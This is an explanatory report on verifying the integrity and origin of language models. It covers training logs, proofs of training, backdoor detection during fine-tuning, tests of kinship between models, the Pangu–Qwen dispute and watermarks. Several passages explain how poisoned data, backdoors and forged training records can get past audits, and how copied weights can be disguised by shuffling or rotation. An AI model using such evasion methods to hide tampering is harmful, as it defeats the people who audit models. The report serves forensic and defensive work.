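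An investigator who tests a suspect model in a laboratory may verify the hash, replay the suspicious input and see nothing wrong because the laboratory has different chips. But a difference between two machines' outputs doesn't prove tampering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that language models' outputs can vary with the type and number of chips, the numerical precision and how many requests the server processes together. Using 32-bit numbers removed most of this variation, but Möller and colleagues' backdoors worked at that precision too. Repeated tests can help tell tampering from ordinary rounding errors, because rounding errors should affect inputs at random, while a planted behaviour should recur for the same input on the same type of device.

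The evidence therefore has to include the whole running configuration. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that current checks cover the model file but not the full environment it runs in. An operator should record the hash of the file it actually loaded, how that file was compressed, and the tokenizer, templates and surrounding code. The record should also include the chip type and count, the driver and numerical library versions, the numerical precision, and the number of requests processed together.

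If nobody kept such a record, the model's outputs may contain clues. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that small variations in outputs could reveal a provider's hardware or how many requests it was processing at once. That might help an outside investigator choose a machine for the replay, but it is much weaker evidence than a record made at the time.

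## What can training records and logs prove?

A signature on a finished model can't expose a change that somebody made during training. To find one, an investigator needs records of how the weights came about. Tan and colleagues list six kinds of statement that a developer could record about a training run, covering its data, code, software environment, settings, hardware, and timing and output. Banerjee and Aarne also want logs of every change to the data and of who approved each release. After an incident, the main records would help as follows:

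| Record | Question it helps answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset manifest (hash, source and date of each file) | Did someone add, remove or edit training data? | Poison already in the data on arrival |
| Log of filtering and processing | At which step did the data change? | Processing outside the logged system |
| Code commits and software versions | Did the training code change, and under whose name? | Code that ran without a commit |
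| Settings and random seeds | Can an auditor repeat the run? | Settings that differ from the recorded ones |
| Checkpoints and loss curves | When did the behaviour first appear? | The exact step, if checkpoints are far apart |
| Job logs | Which machines ran, when, and what did they write? | Training on other machines |
| Access logs | Which accounts touched the data, code or weights? | The person behind a shared or stolen account |
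| Approvals | Who authorised a change or release? | An approver who was deceived or complicit |

These records are most useful in combination. Suppose a model insults users whenever they mention a certain town. An investigator tests the saved checkpoints and finds the behavior in the one from 4 May but not in the one from 3 May. The recorded data order lists the batches used between those checkpoints, the manifest shows that a file containing some of that data changed on 2 May, and the access log identifies the account that changed it. If the developer had kept only the final weights, the investigator would have to search the data for the whole run.

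However, somebody who can edit the training data may also be able to edit the logs.

### Logs that reveal later editing

A tamper-evident log makes later edits visible. In the simplest kind, a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. Here is a log of three entries, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
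| 1 | 09:00 Ana starts run 41 | none | 5d1e |
| 2 | 11:20 Ben replaces data file 7 | 5d1e | a90c |
| 3 | 14:00 Ana saves checkpoint 3 | a90c | 27f4 |

If Ben later changes entry 2 to "Ben opens data file 7", the hash of that entry becomes, say, c3b8. Entry 3 still contains a90c, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would also leave a mismatch.

An administrator who controls both the log and its only copy can get around this. After editing entry 2, they put its new hash, c3b8, into entry 3, recompute the hash of entry 3, and repeat this through the end of the log. This takes a computer moments and produces a consistent chain with a false history. The administrator can also delete the latest entries without breaking the rest of the chain.

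To prevent this, the developer has to give the latest hash to somebody the administrator doesn't control. If an outside auditor received 27f4 at 14:01, the hash of entry 3 in a rewritten log won't match it. The developer could send such a hash every hour, or publish it in a public log like Sigstore's. An insider could then safely rewrite only the entries made since the last hash went out. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest write-once storage, where nobody can overwrite a file, and a rule that several people must approve any change to a dataset.

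None of this guarantees that an entry is true. If Ben's script replaces the file but logs a routine backup, the chain protects that false entry like any other. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged.

### Signed records of a training run

Software developers have a similar problem when they turn source code into a finished program, because users can't see what went into it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording and protecting that process, and in-toto provides a format for signed statements about its steps. Tan and colleagues propose using in-toto statements for training. Each statement would include the resulting model's hash, so nobody could pass off one model's record as another's. Before a model enters a trusted system, a program would check its statements, then admit, quarantine or block the model and log the decision.

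Tan and colleagues have published the design but no test results. They note that SLSA and Sigstore largely do not cover where training data came from or how a model changes over time. They concede that a subtle backdoor may get past the checks.

A signed statement, like a signed model, is only as reliable as the machines that produced it. Hardware attestation is meant to make such statements harder to forge by having the chip sign them. Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, offer a trusted execution environment, a protected mode designed to keep out even the machine's administrator. The chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that should never leave the chip. If that software also hashed the training data while reading it, the signed record could show which code ran on which data.

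Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) point out in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that training with hardware attestation is slower, and that the guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the key from even one chip. Attestation also doesn't check whether the training data is sound, so a run on poisoned data would still receive a valid certificate.

### Why doesn't repeated training give the same weights?

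An auditor who doesn't trust the records could use them to repeat the training and compare the weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government checking every model this way would need as much computing power as all developers use for training. Even if a model was trained as recorded, its weights would usually differ from the auditor's.

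Random seeds fix the deliberate randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, but not the rounding errors described earlier, which vary with the order of the additions. According to Srivastava and colleagues, that order depends on how a chip divides long sums among its processing units and on delays in fetching data from memory. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences grow.

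In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) measured how far a repeated training run drifts from the original. They retrained a small image classifier with the same starting weights and data order, and expressed the error on a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating one step gave an error of 0.001, but repeating the whole run gave 0.955, so an honest repeat ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would.

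Software settings that force a fixed order of calculation reduced the error for this model to 0.569, but did not help with a larger one. They also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Srivastava and colleagues later got identical weights from repeated runs on one type of chip, but not across three types.

### How large a difference should an auditor accept?

Because errors grow over a run, auditors usually repeat short segments, starting each from a recorded checkpoint. They accept a segment if the weights they get are within a set distance, or tolerance, of the recorded ones. Jia and colleagues require the tolerance to be larger than any error from honest repetition and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Honest developers fail if the tolerance is too tight, and forged records pass if it is too loose.

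The tolerance also leaves room for a small malicious change. Suppose honest repeats land up to 2 units from the recorded weights and the auditor accepts anything up to 3. A secret edit that moves the weights by 1 unit will always pass. Such an edit can still matter, because the distance measures the total change across all the weights, not its effect on behaviour. A small change aimed at one behaviour may affect it more than a larger random change would. Small edits in successive segments could also add up without any segment failing, since the auditor starts each segment from the developer's own checkpoint.

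### Proof-of-Learning

Jia and colleagues designed Proof-of-Learning to settle who trained a model, for example after a theft, and to check work done by rented machines. The developer records the training settings, the examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and the weights at regular intervals. The developer then encrypts, signs and timestamps the record.

The verifier first checks the starting weights, which should either pass a statistical test for randomness or come with their own proof, as when a developer fine-tunes an existing model. For each pass through the data, the verifier then repeats only the few training segments where the weights changed most, on the assumption that a forged record will contain suspiciously large changes. When the weights were saved about once per pass, as many developers do anyway, the error from honest repetition was often well below the distance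 between unrelated models.

In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed that this scheme accepts forged records of training that never happened. Producing the forgeries took a small fraction of the computation that real training needs. The scheme applied the same tolerance to every step, which was far too loose for some of them. It also checked only the segments with the largest changes, so a forger who knew this could make sure those were genuine. A tolerance that scales with the size of each change defeated all the attacks known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove it optimal and left open whether a cleverer forger could get past it.

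Even a sound Proof-of-Learning would establish only that the recorded training took place. An insider who puts poisoned examples into the official dataset and trains normally will get a valid proof. The proof would still help an investigator, because it ties the model to a dataset that contains the poisoned examples.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, which is to show that a model came from one particular dataset and no other. The developer hands over a transcript with the training data, code, settings and checkpoints. It must also derive the random seed from the data:

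seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is a number the developer picks to allow more than one experiment. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example gives a completely different order, so a developer can't train a model first and then search for an innocent dataset that fits the checkpoints.

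The verifier recomputes the seed, then looks for signs that the model was trained on each part of the data at the point recorded in the transcript. Models briefly memorise the data they have just been trained on. Choi and colleagues score this memorisation by subtracting the loss on an example from the average loss on text kept out of training. In their tests, the average score for a segment of data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after training on it, then gradually fell. If the peak is missing, the developer may have skipped the data or invented the checkpoint. The verifier needs only about 1% of the examples for this test, and the new checks together use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. Repeating any suspicious segments takes additional compute.

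The main test of the method used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and 18 checkpoints saved after the start of training. The method detected transcripts that joined two different runs, transcripts with made-up checkpoints between real ones, and segments where the developer had skipped part of the data.

Secretly added data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test whether a model memorised examples that nobody disclosed. In one test, Choi and colleagues added 5% program code to a segment of ordinary web text, and in another they added 50% more web text. Both additions changed the weights by an unusually large amount, and rerunning the training for that segment confirmed that something was wrong. A modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. They therefore say that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct edits to the weights.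 A developer might also disguise a large change by misreporting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist before training starts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists this limit, along with the need to give the verifier confidential data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, so that only hashes leave it.

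### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, tried to catch backdoors during training. They imagine a supervisor auditing a developer on the same team. After each training step, the developer reports the batch of data, the settings and the new weights. The supervisor repeats the step from the previous checkpoint with the same batch, but updates only the last part of the model.

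That part always includes the language modelling head, the final layer, which scores every possible next word or word fragment. The researchers found this layer especially sensitive to poisoned data. If its weights differ from the developer's by more than a threshold, the auditor rejects the step. The auditor sets the threshold by repeating honest steps many times and measuring how much the results vary.

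The team tested two backdoors during fine-tuning of four models with roughly 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. One backdoor made a model refuse harmless requests, and the other made it comply with harmful ones. When 10% of a batch was poisoned, the refusal backdoor worked on 16% to 56% of requests with the trigger, depending on the model. At 25%, it worked on 69% to 88%, but the models also refused about 15% to 46% of requests without the trigger, which developers would probably notice in ordinary testing.

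Checking only the final layer revealed a marked difference at around 10% poisoning in three of the four models. In the fourth, Llama 3.2 1B, the difference appeared only at 50%. This exception matters because the refusal backdoor worked best on that model at 10%. Checking a few more layers improved detection there. The researchers also let the developer run up to three undisclosed poisoned steps before reporting. These were easier to detect, since three hidden steps moved the weights more than three times as far as one poisoned step.

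A check was at best about three times faster than a training step, so checking every step would add at least a third to the training time on equal hardware. Auditors could check random steps instead, but they might miss the poisoned one. They can't save time by checking several steps at once, because errors build up in the part of the model that the auditors leave unchanged.

The method requires the developer and auditor to use identical hardware, and it doesn't suit LoRA, which normally doesn't update the final layer. Seddik and colleagues haven't yet tested it on larger models, pre-training or reinforcement learning. Their main measure compares the distance after an attack with the distance after an honest step, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect over a run of many thousands of steps.

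Two kinds of cheating remain possible. First, the developer can report the poisoned batch openly. The auditor then repeats the training step on the same batch and gets matching weights. Catching this requires someone to inspect the data, and inspection failed in the Phantom Transfer experiment.

Second, an attacker can spread poisoned data thinly across training batches. In an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 documents averaging 1,150 tokens (words or word fragments) were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training. One such document would make up about 0.23% of a batch the size Choi and colleagues used for GPT-2. Seddik and colleagues tested no share below 10%.

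### Can an auditor repeat training exactly?

An auditor who could reproduce the weights bit for bit would not need a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this on small models. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final model needs and rounds after each operation, which removes most differences between chips. When a result is so close to the boundary between two rounded values that one chip would round up and another down, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

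With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding record for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step.

If an auditor can reproduce the weights exactly, the auditor can also find when training deviated. Trainer and auditor both hash their checkpoints and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, where each hash covers two from the level below, up to a single hash at the top. All the checkpoints match if the top hashes do. Otherwise, the two parties trace the mismatch down the tree to the first checkpoint that differs, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 checkpoints. A judge with little computing power can then rerun only the training between that checkpoint and the one before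 it, which also protects the trainer against a false accusation.

A dishonest trainer could still choose some of the rounding decisions to its own advantage. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this leaves very little room for manipulation, because the auditor needed to copy only about 20 to 25 decisions per step, and every choice still leads to a model trained on the declared data. The trainer couldn't use these decisions to plant a backdoor of its choosing.

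With Srivastava and colleagues' method, the auditor must see the data and weights and repeat the whole training run to find a deviation. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for a trusted auditor, but they are far slower. In the researchers' comparison, one such proof took 22 minutes for a single training step on 16 images, while their own method took six seconds. They have not adapted their method to training across many chips, which is how developers train all the largest models.

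### What do frontier developers record?

Banerjee and Aarne propose that frontier developers store a snapshot at every training step. Each snapshot could include the weights before and after the step, the calculated changes, the settings, the loss, the random seeds and the batch of data. They acknowledge that this would probably take too much storage. For a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each, saving the weights alone at 100,000 steps would take 1,400 terabytes, and frontier models are much larger. They therefore call for research into training runs that auditors can reproduce. If runs were reproducible, a developer could keep occasional checkpoints and regenerate the steps in between when a dispute arose.

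Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a preferred "Plan A", in which a company records all training data in a tamper-proof way, prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model, and audits the finished model for hidden aims. The stored data could guide that audit, even if filters missed the poisoned data during training. "Plan B" omits the record of the data, and "Plan C" also lacks reliable protection against swaps.

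Forethought suspects that frontier companies are at Plan C, but gives no evidence. It expects many of them to reach Plan A before data poisoning could cause a catastrophe, partly because more capable AI would speed up the engineering. Banerjee and Aarne are more cautious about adoption, since many of the security measures they recommend slow down the people who build models.

Some open developers already publish useful records. EleutherAI, a research group, has published checkpoints for its Pythia models, for example, along with the exact order of their training data. Choi and colleagues ran their memorisation tests on three of these models, the largest with about a billion weights, without asking EleutherAI for confidential records.

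## Was this model made from that one?

Few models come with records as full as Pythia's, so investigators often have to work out a model's ancestry from the model itself. Hugging Face held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and its field for naming the parent model is optional and unverified. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent.

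Suppose a company finds a backdoor in a chatbot that it downloaded under an unfamiliar name. If investigators can show that the chatbot descends from a known open model, they can compare the two and check whether the parent has the backdoor too. If it does, other models built on that parent may have inherited it, and kinship tests can help find them. These tests can also expose a model swap, but only if the substitute has a different ancestry. A poisoned fine-tune of the genuine model would pass because the two are closely related.

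These tests rely on fingerprints, which are traits that a model has without anyone planting them. The most reliable ones require the weights.

### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes weights so little that a direct comparison reveals the parent. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir found a similarity of 0.998 between a compressed copy of Mistral-7B and the original, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

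A similarity score has no error rate, but *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn one into an exact p-value. The null hypothesis is that the two models began training from independently chosen random weights. Under this definition, such models are independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained on the other's outputs.

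The test works because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Anyone can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's output. Random starting weights favour no position, and ordinary training treats all positions alike, so neuron 5 in one model has no reason to resemble neuron 5 in an unrelated model. In a fine-tuned copy, it usually will. The test has three steps:

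1. Measure the similarity between the two models.
2. Shuffle the neurons of the first model at random and measure again. Repeat this, say, 99 times.
3. Count the shuffled versions that score at least as high as the original, add one, and divide by 100. The result is the p-value.

If the original scores higher than all 99 shuffled versions, the p-value is 0.01. A much smaller p-value would require a huge number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a shortcut. They find the best one-to-one pairing between the neurons of the two models, then measure how closely it follows the original order. That measure has a known distribution for random orderings, so no shuffling is necessary.

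The researchers tried the tests on 21 models that share the architecture of Llama 2 7B, which gave 210 pairs, 69 of them related. The shortcut gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. One of the models, Llemma, started from its parent's weights and was trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as the parent had been trained on. The shortcut also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B.

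Because the p-values are exact, investigators can set the false positive rate by choosing a cut-off. The guarantee on that rate depends on assumptions about how only one of the two models was trained, so a developer can test someone else's model without having to trust them.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, get p-values from the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every token the model knows. They calculate the rotation that best lines up the two models' tables. For unrelated models, this rotation should be random. For relatives, it should be close to no rotation at all, or to a simple reordering of the columns. If n is the number of columns and c measures how close the rotation is to the best such reordering, they estimate

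p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! corrects for searching every possible reordering. In one experiment, n was 896 and c was 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

A number that small rules out only coincidence between random starting points. A mislabelled file or a shared random seed is a far more likely source of error. When Zhang and Goldstein trained small models from the same seed on different data, the models looked related although nobody had copied a trained model. Models with different seeds looked unrelated, even when trained on the same data.

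### What if someone reorders the neurons?

An attacker can defeat Zhu and colleagues' exact test by shuffling a stolen model's neurons after fine-tuning it. The model works as before, but its neurons no longer line up with the parent's, so the test misses the relationship.

Their second test works even if an attacker has reordered the neurons. In most current language models, each neuron in the feed-forward layers (the part of the network between the attention steps) multiplies two signals, called "gate" and "up". An attacker who shuffles one set of signals has to shuffle the other in the same way or the model breaks. The researchers therefore run the same text through both models and pair the neurons in one with those in the other twice, once by their gate signals and once by their up signals. In related models, the two pairings agree.

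Zhu and colleagues can't prove that this test gives exact p-values. In practice, its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, and its results for related pairs were close to zero. To simulate a determined attacker, they took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and retrained its 32 feed-forward layers from scratch, one at a time and at a different width. The test still linked each retrained layer to Llama 2.

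None of these tests shows which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. An investigator needs release dates, checkpoints or other records to determine that.

### Comparing answers

If a suspect model is available only through a website or programming interface, investigators can compare its answers with those of the possible parent. In 2024, people traced a model called Llama3-V to the Chinese model MiniCPM partly by asking Llama3-V to read rare oracle bone inscriptions, as Zhang and Goldstein recount.

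Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, offer a more systematic test. They give the same short, random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and record the next token each one produces. They measure agreement between two models as the share of prompts on which both produce the same token. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. They conclude that the suspect and the possible parent are related only if they reject the null hypothesis for every control, with a correction that keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

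Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 480 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 410. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would appear less than once in a thousand tries, so the suspect is more similar to the possible parent than to the control. Descent could explain this, but so could shared training data, and the 5% limit doesn't cover mistaking one for the other.

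Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 models from Hugging Face, none larger than four billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, they identified 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the parents they named were correct. With more prompts, they found more relatives but also more false matches, because the test began to detect slight similarities between unrelated models. When investigators already suspected a particular parent, nearly all matches were correct.

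The choice of controls matters a great deal. A medical model, for instance, needs other medical models as controls, or ordinary similarities between medical models will look like evidence that one was made from another. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct on the more varied of the two collections. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) describes a different output-based test, which also gave occasional false positives when the researchers left out an unrelated model.

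Even a good set of controls may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's outputs differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the outputs of two independently trained models did.

### Using the order of the training data

A developer who kept its training data in the order the model saw it can use a test that works even when models share training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, base the test on the way a model's memory of its training data fades, which Choi and colleagues also used. They named it after the palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of older writing remain under the new.

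The developer runs a random sample of the original training examples through the suspect model and records the probability it assigns to each one. The test statistic is the rank correlation between those probabilities and the order in which the original model saw the examples. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the original training run. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model's probabilities can't depend on that order, even if it trained on exactly the same text, so the p-values are exact.

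The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of data. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for models derived from Pythia and five million for those derived from OLMo, another open model family. Of more than 40 fine-tuned models, all but six gave p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. Three of the weakest results came from models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. Access to the suspect model's probabilities helps, but the researchers could also estimate them from its text replies.

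The test also revealed an apparent error in published records. EleutherAI's documentation describes pythia-2.8b-deduped as trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but the model's memorization matched the data order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

Sometimes an investigator has only text, such as posts from a suspicious account. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried counting fragments that the text shared with different parts of the training data, but this required at least several hundred thousand tokens. A more sensitive method repeats the last part of the original training with the data in a different order, then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained models do. With 640 tokens from a seven-billion-weight model, the median p-value was 0.0014, although a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher.

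Few commercial developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't run these tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. A dishonest accuser could invent an order after seeing the suspect's probabilities to produce a match. To prevent this, the developer should give a hash of the true order to a third party before any dispute begins.

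### What weakens the tests?

**Further training** only slightly weakens tests on weights. *SELF* (2025) describes a fingerprint that differed by less than 21 points between related models and by more than 34 between unrelated ones. Even industrial-scale training on new subject matter did not push a related model into the unrelated range. The training-order test also still worked on one OLMo model after 2.3 trillion tokens of further training, but it then needed 256 million tokens of queries to reach a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

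Replacing a model's vocabulary can temporarily hide its relationship to another model. Zhang and Goldstein discarded a small Qwen model's embedding table and trained a new one with a different tokenizer. They found no significant match after 1.64 billion tokens. By 3.28 billion, the new table had lined up with the old one, and the evidence of a match was overwhelming.

**Pruning and rearranging layers** defeat tests that compare models position by position, but tests that search for matching layers can still work. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which layers it had kept. Zhang and Goldstein showed that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by the last 24. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reported no match for SOLAR-10.7B because it doesn't compare models with different numbers of layers. An investigator who gets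 a negative result therefore needs to check whether the tool was able to compare the two models.

**Merging** combines the weights of several models, and investigators can sometimes work out which models were used and in what proportions. Most merging methods produce roughly a weighted average of the parent models, so Bin Adil and Aamir look for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model. For Monarch-7B, whose creator had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method needs a list of possible parents. When they left another model's true parent off the list, the method assigned 44% to one of that model's grandparents.

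**Distillation** trains a new model on another model's answers. Tests that compare weights cannot detect it because the new model never contained the old one's weights. The new model can still learn unwanted behaviour from the old one's answers. Comparing the two models' outputs may reveal a similarity, but investigators would struggle to tell whether it came from distillation or shared training data.

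**Deliberate disguise** is harder to assess, because researchers can test only the disguises they think of. Adding random noise works poorly. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embedding weights to Llama 3.2 3B, its score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would give, yet their test still found a nearly perfect match. Rotating the weights works better, because it preserves the model's behaviour but hides the match from direct comparison. Rotation leaves some properties of a matrix unchanged, such as its singular values (which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions). Bin Adil and Aamir treat a match in these properties, but not in the weights, as a sign of possible disguise.

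Benchmarks provide little evidence of how well a test works against such attackers. On LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated models, Zhang and Goldstein's test made no errors. Four older tests, set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, found between 37% and 99% of related pairs. But Zhang and Goldstein note that no model in LeaFBench has had the weights inside its attention layers rotated or reordered, and they concede that some combinations of such changes might escape their test.

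Tests on outputs have been tried even less against adversaries. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the suspect model's owner isn't trying to evade their test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test that needs only the suspect's text replies, allows for an owner who knows the general method but not the particular prompts.

### Tools that investigators can use now

Cisco, the networking and security company, has released a free program called Model Provenance Kit. It can compare two models or search for a model's likely relatives among about 150 base models. It first compares their published specifications, such as the number and size of their layers. If these don't settle the matter, it compares the weights in five ways:

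- the geometric relationships between token embeddings
- the sizes of those embeddings
- the small normalization layers, which fine-tuning barely changes
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
- a sample of the weights themselves

The program combines the results into a score from 0 to 1 and uses 0.70 as the threshold for calling two models related. It ignores similarities between tokenizers because unrelated developers often use the same one.

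Cisco tested the program on 111 pairs of models that it chose itself, about half of them related, and reports four errors. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers of half the width, or rebuilding the vocabulary. According to Cisco, the first stage can classify two models as related if their specifications are identical, but independently trained models often share an architecture. Investigators should therefore compare the weights before accusing anyone.

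Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA is designed to be more cautious, and names a parent only when its estimated probability is at least 90%. It downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical seven-billion-weight model and takes about two minutes. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main test and made no false match in 107 unrelated pairs. With so few unrelated pairs, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 3%.

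### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis claiming that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group alleged "upcycling", which means copying the layers of an ordinary model into a larger mixture-of-experts model and training it further. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parts of the network process each token.

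The fingerprint in Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, HonestAGI's paper, is simple. Each layer of a language model has four attention matrices, known as Q, K, V and O. The group calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread, and plotted it layer by layer. This gave four curves per model. They rescaled the curves to remove differences in overall size and measured how closely those of the two models correlated:

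| Matrix | Correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Q | 0.867 |
| K | 0.928 |
| V | 0.939 |
| O | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, they examined a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled from a smaller one, and its curves had kept their shape.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

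zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the Chinese business site TMTPost that Huawei's published code still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Huawei's lab said that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a developer can reuse code and still train its own weights.

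The main technical objection to the fingerprint is that unrelated models can match. The fingerprint reduces billions of weights to four short curves with one point per layer. Two curves that both rise steadily through the network will correlate strongly whatever their origin. Neighbouring layers also tend to be similar, so the curves contain less independent evidence than their length suggests. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that a method called PDF, apparently HonestAGI's, gave high scores to models of independent origin.

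Other evidence supports the fingerprint. Zhang and Goldstein found that it identified 99.2% of related models on LeaFBench and wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs. But a 1% error rate matters if HonestAGI found the match by searching. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and a search through 66 unrelated pairs would have roughly an even chance of producing at least one false match. The correlation of 0.927 was a good reason to investigate Pangu's origin, but it could not support the paper's further accusation that Huawei had fabricated its technical report.

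Both sets of weights were public, so a neutral laboratory could have tried to settle the matter with the more detailed tests. Pangu's different architecture and tokenizer would not have prevented this. Zhang and Goldstein's method correctly linked two upcycled Qwen models to their parents, and it can compare models with different tokenizers using the tokens they share. Their chart of 25 models includes Pangu Pro MoE, but their discussion lists it only as a model of "unclear origin".

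A strong match between individual neurons or embeddings would have been very hard to explain without shared weights. A missing match would have been less conclusive, since Huawei could have disguised copied weights. Huawei's best defence would have been its training records, especially the random starting weights and the earliest checkpoints, backed by hashes an outsider had held since the run began. An auditor could then have repeated some of the first training steps and checked that the later checkpoints followed from them.

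## Can a planted watermark show origin or alteration?

The Pangu dispute depended on traits that nobody had planted. A developer who expects such a dispute can plant a watermark before release and look for it later in a suspect model. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) dates the first model watermarks to 2017, when researchers wanted to prove ownership of stolen copies. Marks for that purpose have to be robust, meaning they survive fine-tuning, compression and other changes. Since 2019, researchers have also developed fragile marks, which should break under any change and so reveal that someone altered the model. One mark can't do both jobs, because a mark that survives fine-tuning can't reveal that fine-tuning took place.

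| | Mark present | Mark missing |
|---|---|---|
| Robust mark | The model probably derives from the marked one | The model is unrelated, or someone removed or hid the mark |
| Fragile mark | The model has probably not changed since marking | Something changed, perhaps innocently |

Researchers often call planted marks "fingerprints" too, so a paper's title is a poor guide to which kind it studies.

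### A mark that survives changes

Many robust marks for language models are secret questions with improbable answers. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, describe one such scheme, Chain & Hash, which works roughly as follows:

1. The owner writes natural questions that ordinary users are unlikely to ask.
2. A cryptographic hash picks a random word as the answer to each question, which limits the owner's freedom to choose convenient answers.
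3. The owner fine-tunes the model on these pairs, with random text around the questions so that the model still responds when other text surrounds them.
4. To check a suspect model, the owner asks the questions and counts the expected answers.

An unrelated model is unlikely to give the planted answers. But each check reveals some of the questions to whoever runs the suspect model, who can then block them. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) recommends that owners plant many question-answer pairs, partly because of this risk. More pairs also reduce the risk of a false match.

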